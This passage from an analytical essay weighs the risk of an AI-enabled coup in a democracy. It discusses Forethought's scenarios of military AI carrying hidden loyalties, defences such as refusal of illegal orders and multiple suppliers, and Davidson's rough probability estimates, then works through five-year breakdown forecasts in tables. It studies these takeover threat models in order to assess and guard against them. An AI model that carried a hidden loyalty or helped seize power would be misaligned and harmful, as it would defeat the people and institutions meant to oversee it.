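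There are also reasons to doubt it. The AI that Forethought describes would have to be far more capable than that of 2025, and most of these routes would require armed forces to deploy it widely. Davidson notes that a modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems, and that secretly controlling all of them might be too hard. Armies already look for foreign sabotage and might discover a hidden loyalty while doing so. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might refuse more reliably than frightened young conscripts. Forethought recommends requiring AI to refuse such orders, using several independent suppliers, and ensuring that no one person controls enough machines for a coup. Forethought also acknowledges that AI would have trouble judging what is legal when a president and a court disagree.

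Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he calls "very made up". He roughly assumes a 40% chance that someone powerful decides to do something outrageous, and a 40% chance that the plan then works. Multiplying these gives 16%, which the other, more likely steps would lower somewhat. He adds that the figure should perhaps be higher, because either a company or the government could attempt a coup. If each had an independent 16% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 29%. He gives no time period, but 10% spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year.

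### A worked forecast

To illustrate how these numbers combine, suppose a rich, old democracy ordinarily has a 0.1% risk of breakdown each year, and an AI transition multiplies that risk by 1, 3 or 9 for five years. The chance of breakdown over those five years is 1 − (1 − multiplied yearly risk)⁵.

| Multiplier | Yearly risk | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
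| 9 | 0.9% | 4.4% |

Only some of the inputs rest on evidence:

| Input | What supports it | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | No breakdowns in 736 country-years, which fits any rate from zero to about 0.4% | The exact figure |
| Multiplier of 1 | Rich democracies' survival of past shocks | That AI would be no more dangerous |
| Multiplier of 3 | Democracies at all income levels after a year without growth | That it applies to rich countries, and to a boom |
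| Multiplier of 9 | Punishment of leaders who had just lost a war | That whole regimes would face the same increase |
| Five years | Nothing in the historical record | The whole figure |

The ordinary rate of breakdown matters almost as much as the multiplier. If that rate is 0.4% a year, the three results become 2%, 6% and 17%. A poorer democracy starts from a much higher risk. Between 1950 and 1990, democracies of all incomes broke down at a rate of 1.6% after a year of growth. Tripling that rate for five years gives a 22% chance of breakdown.

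If the ordinary risk is so low because soldiers are loyal, replacing them would add a new risk rather than scale up the old one, so a multiplier can't capture Forethought's argument. Suppose this adds 1 percentage point a year, in line with the ten-year reading of Davidson's guess. With a multiplier of 3 for everything else, the yearly risk would be 1.3% and the five-year risk 6.3%.

Davidson's 10% already allows for the chance that such a coup never becomes possible. To estimate that chance separately, one could assume a 20% probability that an army deploys such systems early in the five years, and that deployment raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 5.3%. The risk over the five years would then be about 24% with deployment and 1.5% without it, for a weighted average of 6%. The 20% and the 5-point increase are both guesses, but anyone who can see a country's military plans could improve the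 first by counting the armed machines that need no human operator and finding out how many people have to approve an order before those machines act on it.
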